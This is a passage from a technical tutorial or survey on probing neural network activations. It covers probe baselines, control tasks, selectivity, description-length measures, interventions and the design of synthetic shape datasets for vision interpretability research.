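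Ruiz and colleagues got strongly negative R² values when they applied probes to scenes with changed lighting, camera angles or layouts. For the position of the handled object, the median R² was −1.32 on one set of activations and −3.33 on another, and their plots show anything below −1 as −1. New probes fitted on the changed scenes recovered much of the loss in most cases, so the position was evidently still accessible, but encoded differently from how it was in the original scenes. A strongly negative R² is therefore a sign that a probe is being used outside the conditions it was fitted for, and is poor evidence that the information is gone.

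### What a linear probe can fit by accident

A yes-or-no probe on activations with d entries has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the offset b. Give it d + 1 images in general position, which means that no coincidence places them all in a smaller flat subspace. The d + 1 equations

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

then have exactly one solution, whatever the targets yᵢ are. Setting yᵢ to 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" fits any labelling perfectly. With fewer images, there are infinitely many perfect fits.

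A probe on the small shape network's 256-number activation has 257 adjustable parameters, but 200 training drawings give it only 200 equations to satisfy. It can fit all 2²⁰⁰ possible labelings of the drawings, so it would reach 100% training accuracy as easily on random labels as on labels that mark the triangles.

A linear probe can often still fit arbitrary labels on more than 257 images. By a standard counting result, the share of all labellings of n images that it can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses, where d is the number of features. With d = 256, the share is practically 100% for 400 images, exactly half for 514, and about 2 in 10,000 for 600.

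A probe fitted to coin tosses is right on only about half of the test images, so the overfitting is obvious. With real labels it is harder to see. The probe learns to detect triangles but also fits accidents of its 200 drawings, which lowers its test score below what the activations would support with more data. A larger λ and more training images both help. Fitting the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training images shows whether the test score is still climbing at the end. If it is, the score reflects the size of the dataset as well as the network.

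### Probes that are not linear

Many papers report other classifiers, often alongside linear ones and sometimes in place of them.

A nearest-neighbour probe gives a test image the most common label among the few training images whose activations are closest to its own. It measures whether images with the same label have similar activations across all entries of h. Suppose one entry is 1 for drawings with a triangle and −1 for the rest, and the other 255 entries vary independently of it and of one another. A linear probe can put all its weight on the first entry and be right every time, but distances depend almost entirely on the other 255 entries, so the nearest neighbours are nearly random.

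Linear and nearest-neighbour scores can therefore disagree about which network is better. When Erol and colleagues changed the training loss of a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, linear accuracy went from 30.76% to 30.66%, while the share of images whose nearest neighbour had the same class rose from 17.29% to 18.84%.

The shape scores that Erdogan and Lucic reported come from boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each compare single entries of h with thresholds. Trees can express rules that no linear probe can, such as "yes when exactly one of these two entries is positive". They also depend on the axes, because rotating all the activations in the same way spreads what one entry held over many. This makes the property harder for trees to recover, even though the information and its linear accessibility are unchanged. A tree-based score therefore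 reflects both how much a nonlinear classifier can recover and how well single entries happen to line up with the property.

An MLP probe has at least one hidden layer, and with enough units and data it can approximate almost any function of h, so its score comes closer to measuring whether the information is present. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy is uninformative without a baseline.

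If any step between the frozen activation and the score is both trained and nonlinear, such as a hidden layer, trees or learned attention weights, the score no longer measures linear accessibility. Fixed steps such as max pooling don't cause this problem, because they only define a different readout.

Reporting results for both a linear probe and an MLP is often the most informative choice. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks trained on synthetic sequence tasks. In one transformer layer, the linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.961 and the MLP reached 0.969. In another network, the linear probe reached only 0.560 and the MLP did worse, at 0.525, so the low score was unlikely to come from restricting the probe to straight boundaries.

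### Pixels, untrained networks and shuffled labels

A probe may score 95% because of something the network learned, but there are simpler explanations. Each of the following controls tests one of them.

| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The probe receives the image in place of h | The answer was already linearly accessible in the input | The pixel score is close to the activation score |
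| Untrained copy | Same architecture and readout, random weights | The architecture makes the answer accessible without training | The untrained score is close to the trained score |
| Shuffled labels | Training labels in random order | Test data leaks into the fit, or unbalanced labels produce the score | The score beats the best constant guess |
| Control task | Arbitrary labels tied to recurring kinds of input | The probe memorises a table of answers | The control score is close to the real score |

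Alain and Bengio illustrate the first two. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a linear probe on the input made errors on about 8% of test images. When they probed a small convolutional network before any training, the error fell to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. Random layers contain no knowledge of digits, but they produce many nonlinear combinations of pixels, some of which help a linear classifier. If a probe on a trained network had given 1.5%, only the last half point could have been due to training. Comparison with an untrained network is just as necessary for simple drawings of shapes.

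The pixel and untrained-network baselines should be fitted as carefully as the main probe. A 64 by 64 pixel drawing gives 4,096 inputs, compared with 256 from the activation, so the pixel probe needs its own search for λ and probably more images. The probe on the untrained network should use the same layer and pooling as the main probe, and repeating it with a few random initialisations will show how much its score varies.

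*Excess Separability* recommends a further baseline, the strongest classifier that can be built from superficial differences between the two sets of examples. For triangles, this might be a classifier that uses only the number of dark pixels. Unlike the raw-pixel baseline, it can be nonlinear without weakening the argument.

Shuffled labels are the most common control in vision papers, and probes almost always pass. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels of a 1,000-class task and got test accuracies between 0.02% and 0.20%, where guessing gives 0.1%. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random yes-or-no labels to the activations of three vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Average balanced accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53. Probes on the same models separated activations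 for real images from those for blank or noise images at 0.99 or better.

These results are evidence against leaks, but they are little help in judging whether a probe is too powerful. If each image is given its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training can help it on new images, so even a very large MLP would score at chance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this problem by giving every occurrence of a word the same arbitrary label. They studied ELMo, a language network that produces a vector for each word of a sentence, and probed its vectors for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it in both the training and test text, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags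 are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising its tag.

They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and report these results for one layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
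| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, and it could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences or adding a suitable penalty on the weights also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

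Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps a probe memorise.

A probe can score well and still do no better than its control. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes on language models to recover the colour of an object, counting an answer as right if it was among the probe's top ten guesses. The control probe did at least as well as the real probe in all six models, scoring 0.882 against 0.824 in one of them. The task had only about eight colours, so learning which labels were common was nearly enough to score well.

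For images, the researcher has to choose what to label at random in place of words. With generated drawings, a natural choice is a combination of attributes, such as "small square, top left". Each combination gets a random yes or no that applies to all its drawings, which differ in other ways, such as rotation. A linear probe that learns these random labels well could also learn the triangle labels without any help from a representation of triangles.

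A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations taken at successive positions in a language model's written reasoning, where position alone predicts much of the answer. One of its controls shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position, so a probe trained on them could learn only the success rate of each position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling the triangle labels only among drawings with similar numbers of dark pixels would control for the amount of ink in the same way.

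One reasonable objection to selectivity is that it can penalise a representation for being rich. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model with a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the argument for control tasks wrongly assumes the random labels are independent of what the network represents. If a network represents word identity clearly, the random labels are easier for any probe to learn.

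Selectivity is therefore more reliable for choosing between probes on one set of activations than for ranking networks. If a network's activations keep every detail of a drawing, a probe can learn arbitrary tables from them more easily, so the network may look less selective than one that discards the details.

### Description length and sample efficiency

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much training data it needed, so it helps to plot test accuracy against the number of training images. If a probe on one network's activations reaches 90% after 100 images and a probe on another's needs 5,000, the answer is easier to learn from the first network's activations, even if both probes eventually reach 95%.

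Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this into a single number. Imagine that Alice knows the labels, that Bob knows only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Both can train the same probe on whatever labels Bob has already received. The better the probe predicts the next batch, the fewer bits the batch costs, since a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. This is the online code, and its length for n labels with K possible answers, sent in blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, is

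L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The first term is the cost of the first block, for which there is no trained probe.

For example, 1,600 yes-or-no labels might be split into blocks ending at labels 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the labels in the later blocks take an average of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 bits each, those blocks add 60, 80, 120 and 160 bits, for a total of 520. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits, so the compression is about 3.1. If a second network's probe learns more slowly, at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 bits per label, the total is 690 bits. The code lengths differ even though the two probes do equally well on the last block.

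Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. For ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones, with code lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still had a longer code, 302 kilobits against 173. They also tested a variational code, which directly counts the information in the probe's weights, and it gave results that agreed with those of the online code. Code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracies did not.

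Scores based on probabilities penalize overconfidence, so they can be poor even when the probe is accurate. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to the code length. In all five vision-language models studied in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), linear probes were more than 25 percentage points more accurate than control probes on multiple-choice questions. But in three of the models, the probe's loss on held-out questions was worse than the loss from predicting each answer in proportion to its frequency, so the corresponding estimate of information was zero. This discrepancy probably reflects small datasets and poorly calibrated probes, and stronger regularization may reduce it. Code lengths are also comparable only when the images, labels and blocks are the same.

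### Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe can pass all of these controls and still decode information that later layers don't use, as with the object tokens in the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting network. To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

The steps are simple. Run the base model on an image and stop at the probed layer. Alter the activation, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with the original one. There are three common alterations. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along a direction v of length one:

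h′ = h − (v · h)v

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation, while patching replaces all or part of the activation with that from another image. For the shape autoencoder, one could add the "triangle" direction to the 256 numbers for a drawing without a triangle and see whether a triangle appears in the rebuilt drawing.

The probe's weights are often a poor choice for v because they describe how to detect a triangle, and some of them may only cancel noise that other entries share. The difference between the average activations of images with and without triangles is usually a safer direction for steering, because it follows how activations change. If the weights are used and the probe was fitted on standardised activations, each weight first has to be divided by sⱼ. Either direction needs to be compared with changes of the same size along random directions, since any large enough disturbance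 will affect the output.

Negative results also need care. *Refit the Probe* argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The same information may lie along other directions, and fitting a new probe after the ablation can check for this.

Zhou's *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (November 2026) combines a grouped probe with separate interventions. It investigates why two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, raise so many false alarms when they judge whether a construction worker is dangerously close to an excavator. Zhou built 355 pairs of edited photographs. Each pair showed the same scene and worker, with the worker near the excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Qwen called 74% of the far images hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous.

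Zhou averaged the activations over tokens, standardised them within each training fold, and fitted a penalised logistic regression with equal class weights. Both images of each pair went into the same one of the five folds, so that matching a test image to its pair in the training data could neither raise nor lower the score. In this dataset, random splitting might even have lowered the score, because a probe that matched a scene to one from training would have applied the label learned for the other image, which is the opposite of the correct one.

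A probe on Qwen's best layer separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the model's own answers. For InternVL, the probe scored 0.91 and the answers 0.63. Zhou chose the best layer using the same pairs that were used to score the probes, so the probe scores are probably a little too high, but not by enough to close those gaps. Both networks had information about the worker's position that their answers did not fully reflect.

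The interventions, mostly on Qwen, tested what the answer depended on. Zhou swapped the activation at the last prompt token between the near and far images, which reversed the difference between their hazard scores at every late layer. The answer therefore depends partly on position, but less than on the worker's presence. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's hazard score by 1.48, and moving the worker close raised it by only another 0.62. Switching off the eight attention heads most associated with position reduced the gap between near and far images by about 11% but did not reduce the false alarms. Switching off eight comparison heads had almost no effect on the gap.

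Zhou also used the probe to decide when to intervene. When the probe indicated that the worker was far away, Zhou steered the activation away from a hazard answer. The share of far images that Qwen correctly called safe rose from 22% to 58%, while the share of near images it correctly called hazardous fell from 86% to 78%. Raising the threshold for a "hazard" answer on every image would have increased the first share to only 36% for the same drop in the second. Steering every image without the probe did no better than raising the threshold. The gain therefore came from information that was already in the activations but that Qwen's answers had largely not reflected. The same method changed no answers in InternVL.

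The probe for the worker's position performed worse outside the edited scenes. On 140 unedited photographs, half showing real violations, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, although probes for the presence of a worker or an excavator still worked. The grouped folds had tested the position probe on new scenes, but all of those scenes came from the same editing process.

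## Building shape images with known labels

Zhou's probe for a worker's position worked on edited photographs but not on ordinary ones. The easiest way to control the images is to have a program draw them. The properties it varies, such as shape, colour, texture, size, position and orientation, are called the factors of the image set. Because the program sets their values, every label is exact.

People have to label photographs, and the factors in them tend to occur together. Boats are usually on water, so a probe that seems to detect boats may be detecting water. In generated images, the designer decides how strongly two factors are correlated. Suppose each of ten shapes has its own matching colour, which half of its drawings use, while the rest use the other nine colours equally often. If red is the colour matched to triangles, half of the red drawings are triangles, so a probe that reads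 only colour can identify the shape correctly 50% of the time. If the program picks colours independently of shapes, the same probe gets 10%, which is chance.

### The Trifeature and Navon images

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used generated images to study how training changes a network's representation of the factors a task needs and those it doesn't. The networks were AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and ResNet-50. Both are old, but the experimental design is still worth copying.

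Each Trifeature image shows one object, with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A program draws the shape inside a 128-pixel square, rotates it by a random angle of up to 45° in either direction, and places it at a random position in a 224 by 224 pixel image. It then adds the colour and the texture, which has its own random rotation. The dataset has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart, so a network can identify a texture without seeing the object's outline.

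The Navon images show a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each pair of letters appears in five positions, which gives 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images. Rotations again stay within 45°, which matters for letters because an N turned by 90° looks like a Z.

Hermann and Lampinen trained each network to classify one factor and withheld three values of every factor from training. A network learning colours saw seven colours, seven shapes and seven textures in 3,430 training images, which works out to ten for each of the 343 combinations. The 3,570 validation images showed the same seven colours, but always with an unfamiliar shape, an unfamiliar texture or both. A network that had learned "red striped triangle" as a single pattern would do badly on them.

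They then froze the network and fitted a linear probe for every factor, including those irrelevant to its task, using images in which the factors were uncorrelated. On AlexNet, they probed the outputs of the last convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. On ResNet-50, they probed the output just before and just after the final average pooling. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, so small differences between scores mean little.

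### Before and after training

Probes on untrained networks recovered all three Trifeature factors well above the 14.3% expected from guessing. In both networks, colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape, then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On the Navon images, where guessing gives 4.3%, probes on that layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50.

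Accuracy fell in AlexNet's fully connected layers, probably partly because those layers were small. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed them to 29 units for the Trifeature tasks, while the last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers.

Training made the factor that the network learned to classify easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other factors became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these effects enhancement and suppression. Both appeared in both architectures and on both image sets.

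An untrained baseline can reverse what we conclude from a probe's score. Suppose a probe recovers shape 50% of the time from a network trained on colours and 70% of the time from an untrained copy. Training has then made shape less accessible, although comparing the 50% only with the 14% expected from guessing would suggest that the network had learned about shapes.

### When two factors predict the same label

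In another experiment, two factors predicted the label equally well. For example, if every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, a network can classify perfectly using either colour or shape. After training on such images, one factor was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, as in the untrained networks.

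Training sometimes made the weaker factor harder to decode than it was before training. This happened to shape in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer of AlexNet when the network was trained on matched shapes and colours, where either factor predicted the label perfectly. A factor can therefore have a low probe score even if it predicted the label perfectly throughout training.

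Hermann and Lampinen also used datasets in which one factor predicted the label perfectly and a second agreed with it only some of the time. The second factor was usually as hard to decode as from an untrained network, or harder, and how often the two factors agreed made little difference. The second factor became slightly easier to decode only when they agreed in 90% of images.

A further experiment used strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or and therefore a nonlinear network. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer MLP relied more on the easy feature once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time. The hard feature then became difficult to decode, and nonlinear probes did little better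 than linear ones.

### What later work found

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. Each image in the experiments contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the class. The researchers varied availability by resizing the shapes. ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. In experiments on vectors instead of images, linear networks showed little bias towards the more available feature, a single nonlinear hidden layer introduced the bias, and extra depth increased it.

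The order of colour, shape and texture therefore probably depends as much on how Hermann and Lampinen drew their images as on the networks. Larger patterns or smaller objects might well have changed it.

The bias can also fade during training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used handwritten digits with an added colour or patch that correlated with the label. A small network's test accuracy was higher for the added colour or patch than for the digit early in training but not later, and the network partly learned the digits.

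Learning a feature does not remove the imbalance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features at once. After a network had learned them all, its activations still reflected some much more strongly than others, depending on how complex the features were, how common they were and when the network learned them. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training on the hard feature first narrows the gap between easy and hard features, but learning order does not explain all of it.

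Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, studied when and where shape information appears in ResNet-50. They repainted photographs with new textures to make pairs of images that shared only their shape or only their texture. If a unit encodes shape, its values should be correlated across the same-shape pairs. On this basis, they attributed 349 of the 2,048 units in the last stage to shape and 692 to texture. After training on repainted photographs, the figures were 536 and 477. Most of the shape information appeared in the first few epochs.

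The counts are useful for comparing networks but should not be taken literally, because the method divides the units according to relative scores. A different method attributed 499 units to texture in the same network.

### Standard factor datasets

Researchers can sometimes use existing image sets instead of drawing their own. In dSprites, a white square, ellipse or heart appears on a black background in every combination of 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, for a total of 737,280 images. 3D Shapes has 480,000 rendered scenes of one object in a room, which vary the object's shape and size, the viewing angle, and the colours of the floor, wall and object. MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object. Erdogan and Lucic used similar drawings, with eight shapes and 180 probing tasks.

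These sets are convenient, but some of their factors are so simple that a good probe score isn't evidence of what the network learned in training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*) probed DINOv3 on all three. They also drew their own images, called SVG-World, with four people and two animals at varying positions. The table shows R² for linear probes on DINOv3, on an untrained copy, and on the raw pixels of the images shrunk to 32 by 32.

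| Image set | DINOv3 | Untrained copy | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | >0.99 |
| MPI3D, realistic renderings | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | >0.99 |

MPI3D is the only one of the four datasets on which DINOv3 beat both baselines. In SVG-World, each person and animal moves within its own lane, which probably explains why the positions can be predicted so well from pixels. The untrained copy scored 0.33 on SVG-World with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation.

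These scores measure how well probes recover factors like position, size, colour and orientation, but not shape, because Kutluozen and colleagues excluded factors without a natural order. The low scores on dSprites may also come partly from the labels. A square turned by 90° looks the same but has a different orientation label, so no probe can tell the two orientations apart.

Small details separate trained from untrained networks better. In an earlier set of cartoon faces by the same researchers, the untrained copy matched DINOv3 on the position, size and skin colour of the face. For eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, the untrained copy's R² was at most 0.23, while DINOv3's ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

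### Design choices and the errors they prevent

| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose each factor independently | The probe reads shape from a colour that goes with it |
| Randomise position, size and rotation | The probe matches a fixed template or measures the amount of ink |
| Hold out combinations of factors | The probe learns whole combinations, such as "small red triangle" |
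| Add distractor objects | A score on isolated shapes passes for a score on crowded scenes |
| Test on matched pairs | The probe uses clues from the rest of the scene |
| Give labels only to visible differences | Ambiguous labels make a network look worse than it is |

**Position and size.** If a triangle always appears in the same place, a probe on raw pixels needs only one template to find it. Random positions make this much harder. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) drew each of 36 combinations of shape and colour at 81 positions to estimate a typical activation for each combination. A probe can also use size to tell shapes apart, because shapes drawn to fit the same circle have different areas. A square covers about 54% more pixels than an equilateral triangle, so the designer should equalise the areas or vary the sizes enough for them to overlap.

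Leaving a combination of labels out of the probe's training images tests whether the probe generalises to it, while leaving it out of the network's training images, as Hermann and Lampinen did, tests whether the network does.

Kutluozen and colleagues numbered the values of the two factors that had the most values, then withheld from the probe every combination whose two numbers had an odd sum, in a checkerboard pattern. The probe still saw every value of each factor. Withholding these combinations barely affected DINOv3, which scored 0.42 on dSprites, 0.95 on 3D Shapes and 0.85 on MPI3D. The test is probably too easy, because each missing combination lies between others that the probe has seen.

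Holding out a range of values makes a harder test. On the cartoon faces, a probe on DINOv3 reached an R² of 0.96 for face sizes outside the training range, while a probe on the untrained copy reached 0.20. For skin hue, the probes on both networks had a negative R² outside the training range. Whether a probe extrapolates may therefore depend on the factor.

**Distractors and matched pairs.** *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* provides the clearest case for matched pairs. Each of its drawings contains a target, which is a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe has to classify the target's colour and shape. Some of the other objects are lures that share the target's colour or shape, but not both.

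Linear probes on average-pooled activations from SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, were 99.8% accurate when the target was alone. Accuracy fell to 62.8% with 10 to 19 distractors and 40.4% with 40 or more. Guessing would be 16.7% accurate, which suggests that the pooled vector contains some information about the target even with 40 or more distractors.

The results on matched pairs suggested otherwise. For each pair, the program swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which changed the answer but kept the positions and the number of objects of each colour and shape. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both images. Probes on the average over all patches scored 2.8%, the same as guessing. A probe with one learned attention query scored 94.1%, and a probe on the average over only the target's patches scored 99.3%.

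Every scene contained lures in the target's colour, so a probe could do better than chance by counting colours and shapes across the whole scene. With a small nonlinear probe, accuracy on the average rose by 28.4 points as the number of lures with the target's shape increased from one to three.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures* guards against part of this problem. The target appears in half of its images, and the designer sets the fraction of distractors that share exactly one property with the target. This fraction is the same in images without the target, so these distractors do not reveal whether the target is there.

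Matched pairs are simplest when the scene contains only one or two objects. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) placed coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid. To test recognition, they changed the shape and kept its colour and position. To test localisation, they moved the shape and changed nothing else. To test spatial relations, they put one shape in the centre and moved another around it.

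The relation pairs are less well controlled than the others because the central shape never moves. "Left of the square" always means "in the left of the image", so a probe could predict the label from absolute position alone. Moving both shapes would fix this.

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses drawings of coloured shapes and includes a control question about whether two images have the same arrangement, such as a circle to the left of a square, regardless of colour. This helps to distinguish a network that cannot tell which colour belongs to which shape from one that makes mistakes after any change in appearance.

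### From generated shapes to photographs

Effects measured on generated shapes often have the same direction in photographs, but usually not the same size, and sometimes the direction reverses.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* repeated the pooling comparison on photographs, using pairs of questions about two objects of the same kind in one image, such as the colours of the upper and the lower animal. Linear probes got both colours right 1.8% of the time with average-pooled features, 16.2% with an attention query built from the question, and 31.5% with the target's own region. The order is the same as on the drawings, but the scores are far lower, probably in part because of noisy labels and objects with several colours.

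Salazar and colleagues found that shapes and photographs gave similar results in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B for recognition and spatial relations, but not for localisation. They patched the question's tokens with activations from the paired image. For recognition, the answer almost never followed the patched tokens on either kind of image. For spatial relations, it followed them in 98% of shape pairs and 91% of photograph pairs. For localisation, it followed them in none of the shape pairs but in 90% of the photograph pairs. They suggest that localisation differs because a photograph contains other objects, so the network first has to find the right one. Adding distractors to the shape images would be a good way to test this.

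Comparisons with untrained networks can also reverse between datasets. Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes backwards, predicting the activations from the factors, and measured the share of the activations' variation that the factors explain. On 3D Shapes, this share was 0.67 for the untrained copy and 0.11 for DINOv3. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, it was 0.07 for the untrained copy and 0.17 for DINOv3.

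The drawings favour the untrained copy because position, size and colour account for most of the pixel differences between images, so a network that barely transforms its input scores well. The result also depends on how the researcher encodes the labels. When Kutluozen and colleagues coded hue and angle as plain numbers instead of points on a circle, DINOv3 scored slightly higher than the untrained copy on 3D Shapes.

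Results on texture and shape also conflict. In Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature experiments, shape was more decodable than texture. But *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* (Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2023) reports that when images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks go by shape only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. Some of the difference may come from how Hermann and Lampinen drew their textures. Some may also arise because their probes measured what could be decoded, while the other test measured what the network's answer depended on.

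Benarous and colleagues also trained networks on six sets of generated images and then retrained only the final layers on small photographs. The set that produced the strongest reliance on shape did not give the best accuracy on the photographs.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) fits linear probes on photographs to separate an object from its background, then applies them without retraining to images with randomly replaced textures. If the probes still work, they cannot have depended on the original textures.

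Another approach is to use photographs but control which objects appear together. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, selected photographs with two labelled objects, such as an animal and a piece of furniture, so that every combination was equally common. Otherwise, a probe could have guessed the furniture from the animal. Even with this balancing, linear probes on the tokens of one object identified the other with accuracy far above chance, which suggests that attention had spread information about each object across the image.

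## Writing a battery of questions about shapes

When a program draws the images, each factor it varies can become a yes-or-no question, and the researcher has to choose which questions to score together. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a battery of 180 probing tasks about drawings of shapes, and they kept it in the paper's 2026 revision. The battery is simple enough to calculate by hand how many tasks it has, how often each answer is yes, and what a probe can score without learning anything. Some of these results affect how to interpret the battery's scores.

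### The images and the tasks

Each drawing has four quadrants, each holding one of eight shapes chosen at random. Erdogan and Lucic rotate the drawings by random multiples of 90°. A rectangle and a diagonal line look the same after a half turn, so they have only two orientations, while the other six shapes, including a C, have four. In a second setting, the researchers also flip drawings top to bottom.

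The tasks fall into four groups, named after shape (S), position (P) and orientation (O):

| Group | Question | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| S | Does the image contain this shape anywhere? | 8 |
| SP | Is this shape in this quadrant, in any orientation? | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| SO | Does the image contain this shape in this orientation, in any quadrant? | 2 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 28 |
| SPO | Is this shape in this quadrant and in this orientation? | 28 × 4 = 112 |

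That makes 8 + 32 + 28 + 112 = 180 tasks. The paper describes the 32 SP tasks as "8 shapes × 4 orientations", but it must mean four positions, because SP questions ignore orientation and two of the shapes don't have four orientations.

### How often the answer is yes

A given shape is missing from one quadrant with probability 7/8 and from all four with probability (7/8)⁴, or 0.586, so the base rate of an S task is about 41%. An SP task concerns a single quadrant, so its base rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. An SPO task also requires the right orientation, so its base rate is 1/32, or about 3%, for shapes with four orientations and 1/16, or about 6%, for the rectangle and the diagonal line, which have two.

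Erdogan and Lucic report that the answer is no for about 58% of images in the S tasks, 87–89% in the SP and SO tasks, and 97% in the SPO tasks. The calculated figures, 58.6% for S, 87.5% for SP and an average of 96.4% for SPO, agree with these to within about a percentage point.

This check also shows that a shape can appear more than once in an image. The paper's main text describes images with "4 of 8 possible shapes", which could mean that the four shapes are always different. But then every shape would appear in exactly half of the images, and the answer to an S task would be no 50% of the time, not the reported 58%.

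### All four shapes turn together

The base rate of an SO task depends on whether the four shapes rotate together or separately. If the whole image rotates, a shape that is present has each of its four orientations a quarter of the time. A given shape is present in 41.4% of images, so the base rate is 41.4% / 4, or about 10%. For the two shapes with only two orientations, it is about 21%. If each shape rotated separately, the base rate would be 1 − (31/32)⁴, or about 12%, for shapes with four orientations and 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%, for those with two.

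Averaged over the 28 SO tasks, the answer would be no for 88.2% of images in the first case and 86.5% in the second. The reported range of 87–89% fits the first case only slightly better. The paper's method is better evidence, because Erdogan and Lucic define a rotation as an operation on the whole input and trained their small networks on whole drawings rotated at random.

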